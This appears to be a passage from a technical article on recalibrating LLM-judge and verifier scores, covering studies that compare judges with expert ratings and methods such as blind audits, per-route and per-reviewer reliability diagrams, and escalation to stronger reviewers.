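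Image classifiers trained on the labels showed the same pattern and had the fewest misses after group recalibration. Showing people equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cells in the feedback images also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Router owners can learn from both the labels and the score used for recalibration. The labels were known answers rather than the crowd's own decisions, and their mix matched the real images. The recalibration that worked was the last one, applied to the combined score that decided each case. Teams that calibrate separate checks and then combine them should also test the combined score.

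### Matching the average is not enough

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that a successful recalibration can achieve little. They compared 33 language-model judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings of AI-written work by people experienced in the relevant job. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant good enough to use without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

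Isotonic regression almost eliminated the difference in average rating, leaving at most 0.003 points in the 32 set-ups with nearly complete results. But the recalibrated scores explained no more than 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. With the best judge, the typical prediction error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for predicting the average every time.

The recalibrated scores also worked poorly for deciding which responses to accept. Counting scores of 7 or more as acceptable typically misestimated the share of acceptable responses by 10.7 percentage points, because conservative predictions of the average rating rarely reach the top of the scale. Recalibrating directly to the probability of acceptance cut the error to 0.1 percentage points or less, but assigning the same probability to every response did about as well.

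Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation is disagreement among workers that no judge could predict. The ratings also measure approval, and nobody independently checked whether the work was correct. Still, an organisation should compare its recalibrated verifier with a constant score and check the verifier's AUROC.

### Checks that reveal the problem

The most direct check is to draw the reliability diagram twice for the same outputs, once with reviewers' approvals and once with labels from a blind audit. In the worked example, the recalibrated middle band lies on the diagonal in the first diagram but 15 points below it, at 75%, in the second. Fifty audit labels from the band can be enough to detect the gap. If auditors find 38 of the 50 outputs sound, the 95% interval runs from 63% to 86%, which rules out the predicted 90%.

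A score can be calibrated to one definition of success and not another, so auditors need a written standard. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) notes that code can count as correct because it passes its tests, matches a known answer exactly or satisfies a reviewer. Reports should therefore state which labels each calibration figure uses, for example "calibrated to approvals, March" or "calibrated to blind audit, March".

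The team should draw a separate diagram for each route. Recalibrating on the review log more or less guarantees that the review route's points fall on the approval diagonal, but the pass route's points could be anywhere. A single diagram for all outputs can hide miscalibration if errors on the two routes cancel out.

Separate diagrams for each reviewer show how much calibration depends on who is working. Suppose two reviewers receive middle-band outputs at random, and one approves 80% while the other approves 97%. If neither rejects sound outputs, the first misses 20% of defects and the second misses 88%. A score fitted to their combined decisions would reach 0.90 once the second reviewer handled about 60% of the queue, so a change in the rota could release the band. Reviewers can be compared fairly this way only if they get similar cases.

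*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) recommends regularly showing reviewers some items that the model is confident about and checking whether the correction rate on those items differs between groups of reviewers. In the system described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the judge and a first reviewer independently label each sampled conversation, and a stronger reviewer settles their disagreements. The team should also send the stronger reviewer a random sample of the agreements to catch errors that the judge and first reviewer share.
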